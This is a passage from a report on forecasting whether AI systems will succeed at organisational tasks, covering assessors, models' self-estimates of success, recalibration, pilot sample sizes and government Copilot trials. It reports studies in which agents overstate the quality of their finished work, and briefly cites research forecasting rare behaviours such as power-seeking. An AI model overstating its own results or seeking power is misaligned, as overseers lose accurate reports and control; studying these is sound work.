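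Embeddings did far better on familiar tasks in the ADeLe study, probably because that study mixed easy tests with hard ones. An assessor that can identify which test a question comes from can estimate the chance of success fairly well, but this doesn't help it distinguish between questions within a single test. Reliance on identifying the test would also explain why embeddings failed completely on unfamiliar tests. A department that wants to know which of its grant applications an AI system will get wrong has a harder problem, because its applications all use the same form and so resemble questions from a single test.

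An assessor that can't pick out individual errors may still predict how many there will be. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a set of questions by averaging an assessor's predictions for the individual questions. The assessor's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how accurate these estimates were. As long as the predictions are well calibrated overall, the ones that are too high and the ones that are too low cancel out in the average. The department could therefore use such an assessor to budget for corrections, even if staff had to check every application to find the mistakes.

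### Predictions for a new model

An assessor fitted to one model's results may be wrong about the next version. Fitting a new assessor usually requires running the new version on thousands of questions with known answers. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce this to about 100 reference questions. They fitted a general assessor to the results of many earlier models, so that it could predict whether a new model would answer other questions correctly from its results on the reference questions.

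In one test, the assessor was fitted to the results of OpenAI's older models and used to predict those of four versions of GPT-4. On familiar kinds of question, it did nearly as well as an assessor fitted to GPT-4's own results on the full set of questions. Picking the reference questions at random worked about as well as more sophisticated methods. An organization could therefore assemble a reference set without special expertise, but it would also need earlier models' results on a much larger set of questions.

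All the assessors did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and even the one with the most data sometimes did poorly. The researchers suggest that the models of that time may have been inherently hard to predict, or that embeddings capture too little of what makes a question hard. ADeLe's later success on unfamiliar tests supports the second explanation, although it involved different models and questions.

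*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a way to predict a new agent's overall success rate without fitting an assessor. Panels of language models estimated the agent's score on a set of cybersecurity tests from a description of the agent and the scores of other agents. Their calibration error was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one of the tests, the largest error came when the new agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. This is a serious weakness for an organization that wants to know what the latest model can do.

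### Coding agents

Most of these assessors predict answers to single questions. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) extended item response theory to agents on four sets of programming tasks, such as fixing reported bugs or making a program run faster. They split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They estimated a task's difficulty from its features, including an AI model's ratings of how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how easy it is to check.

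This method lets researchers estimate a task's difficulty without anyone attempting it. For new tasks from a familiar set, AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 when the AI model's ratings drew on the task description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. With the description alone, it was 0.71 to 0.79. The lower range is the relevant one for a manager, who has a description of the proposed work but no solution.

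Even these figures may be too high for an organization that has already chosen its agent. The researchers pooled results from strong and weak agents, so a predictor that used only each agent's average success rate had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73. With a single agent, that predictor would do no better than guessing. On the tasks about making programs faster, adding the task description did not improve its predictions.

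The researchers also tested their predictions on two sets of tasks left out of the fitting. The best AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for predictions based only on the language model's average. Ge and colleagues regard these difficulty estimates as a rough starting point.

Splitting an agent's ability into a part from the model and a part from the scaffold makes it possible to predict how an untried combination of the two will perform, provided each already has some results. On one set of tasks, this estimate of a new agent's ability was about as accurate as one based on ten randomly chosen trial tasks. After about 40 trial tasks, the initial estimate made little difference.

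### Checking suitability without known answers

Organizations often lack *labelled data*, meaning cases whose right answer they already know. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, looked for ways to tell without such data whether an AI system suits a task. They gave four language models rows from 31 data tables and asked for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They also had the models predict other columns of the same tables, which brought the total to 316 tasks. In this study, AUROC measures how well the language model itself predicted the outcomes.

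GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a median AUROC of 0.72 on the 31 main tasks. Within many of the tables, it predicted some columns worse than guessing and others with an AUROC above 0.9. Differences between tasks on the same table accounted for 81 percent of the variation in performance. So a hospital that finds AI is good at predicting one thing from its patient records has little reason to expect good predictions of another.

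Some outcomes are harder to predict than others, so the researchers divided each score by that of a conventional statistical model trained on labelled data. The table then explained 53 percent of the variation. Language models therefore seem to be better at some subjects than others, relative to what is possible. But the hospital needs good predictions, and AI may predict a subject poorly even when it does about as well as any method could.

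The best sign that a model suited a task was a wide spread in its predictions. A model that gives nearly every patient the same risk can't separate those who will return from those who won't. Across the 31 main tasks, the standard deviation of the predictions explained 60 percent of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27 percent for a small Llama model. The language models' own ratings of how well they would do were a weaker guide.

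For GPT-4o-mini, tasks where the predicted risks had a standard deviation of at least 0.4 had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. A model would reach that standard deviation by giving half the patients a 10 percent risk and the other half a 90 percent risk. Such a wide spread doesn't guarantee good predictions, since confident predictions can be wrong, and the researchers found clear exceptions. They recommend using the measure to decide which tasks to investigate first, then testing on labelled data wherever mistakes would matter.

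The measure also applies only to tasks where the AI system gives a number for each case. It would work for the UK guidance's hypothetical system for deciding which patients get support first, but not for one that summarizes documents.

### Accepting some cases and refusing others

An assessor is most useful when an organization can give some cases to AI and the rest to staff. Suppose an AI system would check 800 out of 1,000 grant applications correctly. Each correct check saves £10 and each wrong one costs £40, so the system breaks even at 80 percent accuracy and using it on every application gains nothing. A well-calibrated assessor gives 400 applications a 95 percent chance of being checked correctly, 300 an 85 percent chance, 200 a 65 percent chance and 100 a 35 percent chance. The department sets a minimum chance, and staff check any application below it by hand.

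| Minimum chance of success | Applications given to AI | Errors | Error rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20 percent | £0 |
| 65 percent | 900 | 135 | 15 percent | £2,250 |
| 85 percent | 700 | 65 | 9.3 percent | £3,750 |
| 95 percent | 400 | 20 | 5 percent | £3,000 |

Raising the minimum lowers both the error rate and the *coverage*, the share of cases given to AI. The department gains most by accepting every group above the break-even point and refusing the rest. The assessor in this example has an AUROC of 0.79, roughly what ADeLe achieved on unfamiliar tasks, so an assessor can make a worthless proposal useful even if it separates successes from failures imperfectly.

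Poor calibration would reduce the gain. If the system were right on only 75 percent of the applications rated at 85 percent, accepting them would lower the department's gain from £3,000 to £2,250.

Some organizations set a maximum error rate instead of weighing costs. PredictaBoard measures how many cases an assessor can accept within such a limit. In the example, the department could give AI 700 applications with a limit of 10 percent, 400 with a limit of 5 percent, and none with a limit of 4 percent. Pacchiardi and colleagues found a similar drop in their experiments, where many of the best pairs could accept a good share of questions with a limit of 20 percent, far fewer at 10 percent, and almost none below 5 percent. The most accurate language model in the comparison answered only 75 percent of the questions correctly, so a stronger model would let the assessor accept more questions.

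They also argue that a less accurate AI system can be the better choice if its failures are easier to predict. A system that checked only 600 applications correctly would gain the department £6,000 if an assessor identified every failure beforehand. That is more than the 80 percent system gains at any setting, though no assessor in these studies is close to perfect.

### Obstacles to use in organizations

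To build its own assessor, an organization has to run the AI system on many of its cases and grade the results. It then knows the average success rate, so the assessor is useful mainly for deciding which future cases to give to AI. An assessor fitted to public tests avoids this work, but the organization still needs some graded cases of its own to check whether the predicted probabilities are accurate for its cases.

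Model updates create more work. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that providers retire old versions of their models, so users may have to switch even if the old version was good enough. Fitting an ADeLe assessor to the new model takes about four seconds on a laptop, but someone first has to run the model on the rated questions and grade its answers. The 2025 scales also need extending, because they group together all questions at level 5 and above, and those questions best show the limits of current models.

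Most of the evidence comes from questions with one right answer or code that a program can test. These studies don't show how well an assessor would predict whether a manager will accept a briefing note, which two graders may judge differently. Ge and colleagues' method treats each attempt as a success or a failure, so it can't represent a draft that needs an hour of corrections. Even a perfect assessor wouldn't show whether people would work faster with the AI system or whether the project would pay for itself.

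None of these studies describes an organization using an assessor to approve or reject proposed projects. Microsoft presents ADeLe as a way to anticipate failures before deployment and suggests using it in policymaking and security auditing, but names no organization that does so. Ge and colleagues intend their predictions mainly for people who design tests or develop agents. The closest commercial product that Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues mention is a *router* sold by the company Martian. A router sends each request to whichever language model seems most suitable, based on cost and speed as well as quality, so it is useful only after an organization has decided to use AI for the work.

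## AI systems' predictions of their own success

An assessor needs a record of past successes and failures, which many organizations don't have. It is much easier to describe a task to an AI system and ask how likely the system is to succeed. The system can give an estimate before, during or after the task. Only an estimate made beforehand can help an organization decide whether to assign the task to it. Estimates made during the work may show when to stop an attempt, and estimates made afterwards may show which results staff should check first.

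### Before the work

Barkan and colleagues asked language models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at rating the tasks they could solve above those they couldn't. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the models that have it, because those models could otherwise have solved a task before giving their estimate, so the results may not apply to these models as organizations normally use them.

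Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks, most of which required changes to several files in a real software project. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made the estimates. Before the work began, this second agent could read the project's files but not change or run anything.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
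|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35 percent | 22 percent | 27 percent |
| Average estimate after the work | 73 percent | 77 percent | 61 percent |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In the study, Gemini agents succeeded on 22 percent of tasks but predicted a 77 percent success rate when reviewing finished work. Their estimates before starting the work averaged 99 percent, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as more likely to succeed than others.

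Asking three models instead of one did not help. Before starting, all three predicted the same outcome on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. On tasks this hard, a manager learns very little when models from three providers all predict success.

In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues reported that the open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of command-line tasks, while two small, weaker models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88 percent. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

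GLM-5.2's estimates had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) on the easier set. Its average success rate there was 73 percent, and predicting 73 percent for every task would have scored about 0.20. By this score, an organization that had already measured the model's average success rate would have gained nothing from asking it for an estimate on each task.

Overconfidence can lead to bad choices even when a model acts sensibly on its own estimates. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row, chosen so that it could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its own success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

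Some models did better after they were shown their own results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers. Its profits rose because it declined more offers, although it had not become better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 was also shown its failures, but it kept accepting offers at almost the same rate and earned about nothing. Including past results in the instructions is therefore worth trying, but an organization has to check whether it works with its own model.

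### During the work

Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 499 tasks from real software projects and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after every action, such as opening a file or running a test. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

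In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the AI systems' confidence usually fell as they worked. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17 percent, below its actual success rate of 27 percent. But its estimates had fallen about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed, and its AUROC was only 0.52. Stopping work whenever confidence dropped would have ended many attempts that went on to succeed. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first quarter of the work and the halfway point.

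The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge the work in progress. These differences may explain why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other. In both, changes in confidence were an unreliable sign of how the work was going.

### After the work

Finished work provides more evidence than a task description, but it can look convincing when it is wrong. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the estimating agent gave a 45 percent chance of success and identified a technical name that would be hard to find without outside documentation. The finished code failed, but it looked plausible, and the reviewing agent gave it an 82 percent chance of success after reading it.

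For all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after an ordinary review, but with only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. On Barkan and colleagues' longer tasks, four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after the work than at the first step. The evidence suggests that an organization may lose little by asking for an estimate before it pays for the work, though it doesn't show that early estimates are generally better.

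Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates of success by about the same amount for good and bad work, so it made the agent more cautious but no better at finding the failures. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed work than for successful work, but this difference could be due to chance.

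*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies. In one, both had to identify 20 quick sketches. After a short practice round, they predicted their scores, and at the end they estimated them again without seeing the answers.

| | Predicted beforehand | Actual score | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
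| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate, while both chatbots' estimates became worse. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel writes that the research showed only people could adjust their expectations. In a trivia study, however, two Claude models estimated their scores more accurately after answering the questions than before. People predicted their average score almost exactly beforehand, but afterwards believed they had done worse than they would have by guessing.

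Newer agents still overestimate the quality of their finished work on long technical projects. *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), a test of engineering work, had models read the records of their own attempts and forecast their scores on hidden test cases. The forecasts were too high. When the hidden cases were designed to differ from the ones the models had practised on, the models predicted only 27 percent of the drop in score. If a score fell from 80 to 40, a forecast with this error would be about 69. An organization faces the same problem when its live cases differ from the samples it gave the agent.

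AI systems may predict their own results poorly even when they give a range instead of a single figure. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), agents designed computer hardware and predicted a range for its performance before a simulator tested it. The simulated result fell within the predicted range 0 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the agent.

### Questions other than confidence

How well a model predicts its own failures can depend on what it is asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 language models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, the effort required, their ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This gain is probably somewhat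 exaggerated, because the researchers used the same results to identify the best rating. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on tasks that mainly required recalling facts.

Most of these ratings came after the task, but one test was closer to a feasibility decision. The researchers asked models to consider the effort, their ability or their confidence before answering, and let them decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28 percent of the hard questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 35 percent of those it answered after considering its confidence, 39 percent after considering effort and 42 percent after considering all three. Gemini 3.0 Flash declined so few questions that its accuracy hardly changed. Most of Claude's answers were wrong even when it considered all three, so asking about effort is an easy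 improvement but doesn't replace checking the answers.

A task can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the AI system's ability, such as a missing file. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with obstacles of this kind. The agents recognized the obstacle in 84 percent of cases, but in just 41 percent they also acted accordingly and kept to their judgement when challenged. A manager might therefore do better to ask an agent to list what is missing than to rely on it to stop. Specialists may be better judges of feasibility, since their feasibility ratings in *SciPredict* tracked accuracy and the models' ratings did not.

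### Recalibration

An organization that has graded some of an AI system's past attempts can use the results to correct the system's stated probabilities of success. *Recalibration* replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed among the tasks that received it.

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Recalibrated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 100 | 40 | 40 percent |
| 70 percent | 100 | 20 | 20 percent |

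The Brier score improves from 0.45 to 0.20, but the AUROC stays at 0.62. Every task in the first row still ranks above every task in the second, and nothing distinguishes the first row's 40 successes from its 60 failures. Recalibration can't improve discrimination because it uses no information about a task except the number the agent gave.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies to agents, separates the two effects:

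Brier score = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r).

Here r is the overall success rate, 30 percent in the example. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and r, so it measures how well the estimates separate easy tasks from hard ones. The original score is 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.45. Recalibration removes only the 0.25, which lowers the score to 0.20. Predicting 30 percent for every task would score 0.21, so nearly all the improvement comes from knowing the average success rate.

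Recalibrating the agent's estimates can still change a decision. With a break-even point of 30 percent, a department would accept all 200 tasks based on the original estimates but only the first 100 based on the recalibrated ones.

A simple recalibration reduced the expected calibration error of GPT-5.2 Codex's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 in Kaddour and colleagues' data. Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced it only to 0.30. But such a correction, like an assessor, may not carry over to other kinds of task or to a new version of the model. An organization also needs graded attempts to recalibrate.

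### Training agents to predict failure

Better discrimination has to come from more information or from training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state, at each step of a task, the probability c that its attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing by stating a number that is too high or too low.

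Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in simulated household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in text-based games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in simulated online shopping. Much of this improvement may reflect how far each attempt had progressed. A formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model in the first two settings.

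Hathidara then trained the agent while it did the household tasks and separated the effects more carefully. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. From its first step, the agent could identify tasks it was likely to fail, which is useful for deciding whether to assign a task at all. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. The model was also far smaller than today's leading systems, and the study did not include office work.

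### Calibration and discrimination in newer models

Calibration has improved in several newer models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence matched actual success rates much more closely in recent models, particularly Claude models, than in earlier ones. Newer models also became somewhat better at telling which simulated customer service tasks they would solve, but on web research and file handling this ability mostly stagnated or declined. In Barkan and colleagues' programming tasks, only the Claude family showed a trend towards better discrimination, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

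A model can become better calibrated without learning more about its limits. If it predicts a 90 percent chance of success on every task, its calibration improves when its success rate rises from 50 to 85 percent, even though its estimates haven't changed. An organization that gives the same model harder work would find it overconfident again.

Some recent models are underconfident. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models read recent research papers, propose 415 small experiments and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold the models had set. On average, the probabilities from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low, while those from GPT-6 Astra and three other models were too high. Overall, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for predictions based on the average success rate for the other papers.

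These forecasts were about the results of experiments that other agents ran, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can predict its own ability to finish a task. The agents that designed the experiments were not measurably better at forecasting than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments. An organization may therefore get as good an estimate from a new session as from the agent that wrote the proposal.

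An earlier model was also underconfident. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 predicted that it would answer 14.1 of Cash and colleagues' 22 trivia questions correctly and got 16.2 right. Whether AI systems overestimate or underestimate their success varies with the model as well as the task. Developers' estimates of the time AI saves also err in both directions.

### How people use AI's confidence

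A model may have useful information about its chance of being right that never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the probabilities that the models assigned internally to those answers, which users don't normally see. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, these people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

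Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognizing errors. People responded sensibly, though, to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most participants lacked the knowledge to correct a wrong one. A warning about a doubtful result is most useful when the recipient can do the work or pass it to someone who can.

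Showing people better-calibrated AI probabilities does not necessarily improve their own calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw an AI system's original probabilities while doing a yes-or-no classification task, and others saw recalibrated ones. Only those who saw the original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The original probabilities were more cautious, and people's responses became more cautious too. Organizations that recalibrate an AI system's estimates should therefore check how staff respond to the new ones.

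People may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model and questions for which the AI advice was almost always wrong.

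In one experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent of the time for people who could ask AI for advice. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 points, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared unrequested.

When people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice less often and were more accurate. But having AI still made them less willing to decline to answer. In the experiment with the clearest reminders of the payments, people with money at stake declined 41 percent of the time without AI and 8 percent of the time with it.

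Because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, the loss of accuracy doesn't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. Stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly. The experiments also didn't involve decisions about AI projects. If the effect extends to such decisions, a manager who asks an AI system whether it can do a new kind of work may accept a confident answer when nobody knows yet.

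## What a pilot can establish before deployment

An organization that can't rely on predictions from its staff or from an AI system can test the system on a sample of its own work. The pilot measures the failure rate, and testing more cases makes the measurement more precise.

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI system to read incoming letters and send each one to the right team. A correctly sorted letter saves £1 of staff time, and a misdirected one costs £49 in delay and extra handling. By the break-even rule, the agency can tolerate a failure rate of up to 2 percent.

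### How many letters to test

If the system fails on a share f of letters, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of n letters in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is called the *rule of three*. A medical article, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. After 100 letters without a mistake, the agency can say only that the failure rate is probably no higher than 3 percent. Lowering that limit to 2 percent takes about 150 letters without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The documentation for *reliability*, a software package for engineers,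 gives the exact figure as 2,995. If staff need three minutes to check each letter, 150 letters take about a day of work and 3,000 take 150 hours.

A much smaller pilot is enough to reject a bad system. A system that misdirects a fifth of all letters has about a 1 percent chance of handling 20 letters without a mistake. The agency can therefore start with 20 letters and pay for a larger test only if the system does well.

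If the agency insists on a perfect score, it will also reject many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent, half of what the agency can tolerate, has a 78 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 150 letters. The agency can allow some mistakes in the pilot if it tests more letters.

| Mistakes allowed | Letters needed to show a failure rate below 2 percent | Chance that a system with a 1 percent failure rate passes |
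|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 22 percent |
| 1 | 240 | 31 percent |
| 5 | 525 | 57 percent |
| 10 | 850 | 76 percent |

The agency has to choose a row before the pilot starts. If it adds letters whenever the result is disappointing and stops as soon as the result is good enough, a bad system has several chances to pass.

### Choosing the letters

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three is valid only when cases are independent, each case has two possible outcomes and the probability of each outcome is constant. The tested letters must also resemble the ones the system will handle later.

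Suppose one letter in ten is handwritten, and the system misdirects 30 percent of those but only 0.5 percent of the typed ones. It will misdirect about 3.5 percent of all letters, which is too many. But if the agency tests only typed letters because they are easier to collect, the system has a 47 percent chance of sorting 150 of them without a mistake. The agency can avoid this problem by picking letters at random from everything that arrives, over a period long enough to include seasonal forms, though this may delay the decision by months. A random sample of 150 would still contain only about 15 handwritten letters. To show that the failure rate on handwritten letters alone is below 2 percent, staff would need 150 of them, which means going through about 1,500 letters.

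Clustered errors make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If m letters use each template and the correlation between the results of two letters on the same template is ρ, then n letters provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the agency tests 600 letters, 20 from each of 30 templates, and finds no mistakes. If the results are independent, the upper limit is 0.5 percent. With a ρ of 0.2, the 600 letters are worth 125 and the limit is 2.4 percent. If the template alone decides whether the system succeeds, they are worth only 30, and the limit is about 10 percent. A pilot without mistakes can't reveal which of these is true, because estimating ρ requires some failures. It is therefore safer to test a few letters from each of many templates than many letters from a few. That costs more, since staff have to collect letters from more offices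 and learn the correct destination for unfamiliar forms.

### Checking the results

Graders also miss mistakes. If they catch only 60 percent of misdirected letters, 150 letters that seem correct give an upper limit of 3.3 percent on the error rate instead of 2, and the agency needs 250 letters to bring the limit back to 2 percent. It can measure how many mistakes graders miss by adding letters it has misdirected on purpose. A second grader who also catches 60 percent would raise the share caught to 84 percent, but only if the two tend to miss different mistakes. Checking would also take twice as long.

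Users are particularly unreliable at grading their own work with AI. In the Copilot trial at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, 43 percent of the 300 people whose diaries the evaluators analysed said they had never encountered false information presented as fact. Some may not have noticed it. For a few tasks, the evaluators had an analyst score the results without knowing who had used Copilot, which avoids this problem but takes an expert's time.

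Staff who know that managers are watching a pilot may also check the AI's choices more carefully than they will a year later. To measure the system's own accuracy, the agency can have staff sort the letters as usual, without seeing the AI's choices, and then compare their choices with the AI's. This saves no time during the pilot, because staff still do all the work. It also doesn't show how well staff would catch the AI's mistakes, which the agency can learn only from a longer trial in ordinary conditions.

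The first weeks of such a trial can also be misleading. At the Department for Business and Trade, the share of licence holders who used Copilot on a given day peaked at 50 percent on 8 October 2024, about a week into the pilot, but averaged 30 percent on working days over the three months. A forecast of total time savings based on that peak would have been far too high, even if the estimated saving per use had been correct.

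### After the model changes

A pilot measures one version of a system. If the provider updates the model, the failure rate may change, and the pilot's upper limit on it no longer applies. The agency can ask for a contract that fixes the version for a time, but the agency then misses improvements.

It can also keep the test letters and run every new version on them. This takes little extra work, because staff have already decided where each letter should go. If an update raised the failure rate to 3 percent, testing it on 150 saved letters would reveal at least one mistake 99 percent of the time. But new letters gradually become less like the saved ones, and a provider that obtains the saved letters could tune its system to them. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to make sure that vendors don't rely on test data to train their systems.

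### Rare and costly letters

Suppose one letter in 2,000 comes from someone who is about to lose their home, and misdirecting it does harm that the agency values at £50,000. If the system misdirects a tenth of these letters, the harm averages £2.50 per letter received, more than the £1 that a correctly sorted letter saves. The project would be a net loss even if the system sorted all other letters perfectly. A random sample of 150 letters has only a 7 percent chance of containing even one such case.

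The agency can collect urgent letters from past records and test the system on them separately. If it sorts 300 of them without a mistake, the upper limit on its failure rate for urgent letters is 1 percent, and the expected cost falls to at most 25 pence per letter received. But the agency gets only 300 urgent letters in every 600,000, so this is practical only if staff have kept a record of them. Having people read every letter first would also prevent the harm, but it would remove most of the savings.

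*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. The method estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it will produce a particular unwanted behaviour. A query with a one in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour will almost always look harmless when tried once, but the estimated probability shows the risk. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. By extending this trend, they could forecast unwanted behaviours across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

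An agency could in principle test 1,000 letters this way and forecast the risk over a million. But the behaviours that Jones and colleagues forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, so their results are only indirect evidence about clerical mistakes. The forecast would also assume that future letters come from the same mix as the tested ones. A form introduced after the test could cause failures that could not be predicted from the trend.

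### What government trials of Copilot measured

Each letter in the letter-sorting pilot has a right destination, an advantage that many real pilots lack. Governments that tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for many kinds of work, mostly asked staff how much time it saved.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2024) describes the Australian government's six-month trial of Microsoft Copilot, announced in November 2023. According to The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results*, 56 agencies received nearly 6,000 licences, and more than 2,000 participants gave feedback. The evaluation found that Copilot could save staff up to an hour a day. That figure describes the best cases, not the average, so it is a poor basis for a budget. Some questions had only a few hundred answers.

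Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Its evaluation (DWP, 2026) improved on earlier British trials by including a comparison group, surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence. It also describes an earlier trial with no comparison group, in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A large sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for a general tendency to overestimate savings.

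| Copilot users' own estimates of time saved per day | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than an hour | 30 percent |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 33 percent |
| Less than 30 minutes | 27 percent |

These estimates average 28 minutes a day even if each answer is counted at the bottom of its range. DWP also compared users statistically with non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes. That figure doesn't confirm the users' estimates and isn't clearly more cautious, because it is the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, ranging from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, so someone who did all the tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours, although only 30 percent of users said they saved more than one hour.

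The estimate also depends heavily on how DWP adjusted for interest in AI. Without that adjustment, the saving was 10 to 12 minutes. DWP argues that people keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, so ignoring their interest hides part of the benefit. That may be right, but users reported their initial interest only after months of using Copilot, and a good experience may have biased their memory of it. DWP acknowledges this problem and the lack of measurements from before the trial. Staff got licences on a first-come, first-served basis or because colleagues nominated them. Allocating licences randomly among the applicants would have taken little effort and made the two groups much easier to compare.

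The Department for Business and Trade assigned about 30 percent of its Copilot licences at random. These users' satisfaction showed no statistically significant difference from that of volunteers, but they returned only 18 percent of the diaries, or about 54. Those who disliked Copilot may have been less likely to return one.

The department also corrected its diary figures in a way other organizations could copy. It first subtracted the time each task took with Copilot from the user's estimate of the time without it. If the user threw away the result, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted the time spent as a loss. It then watched a few people do short tasks with or without Copilot. The table gives the minutes saved and the accuracy of the observed work, rated from 1 to 5.

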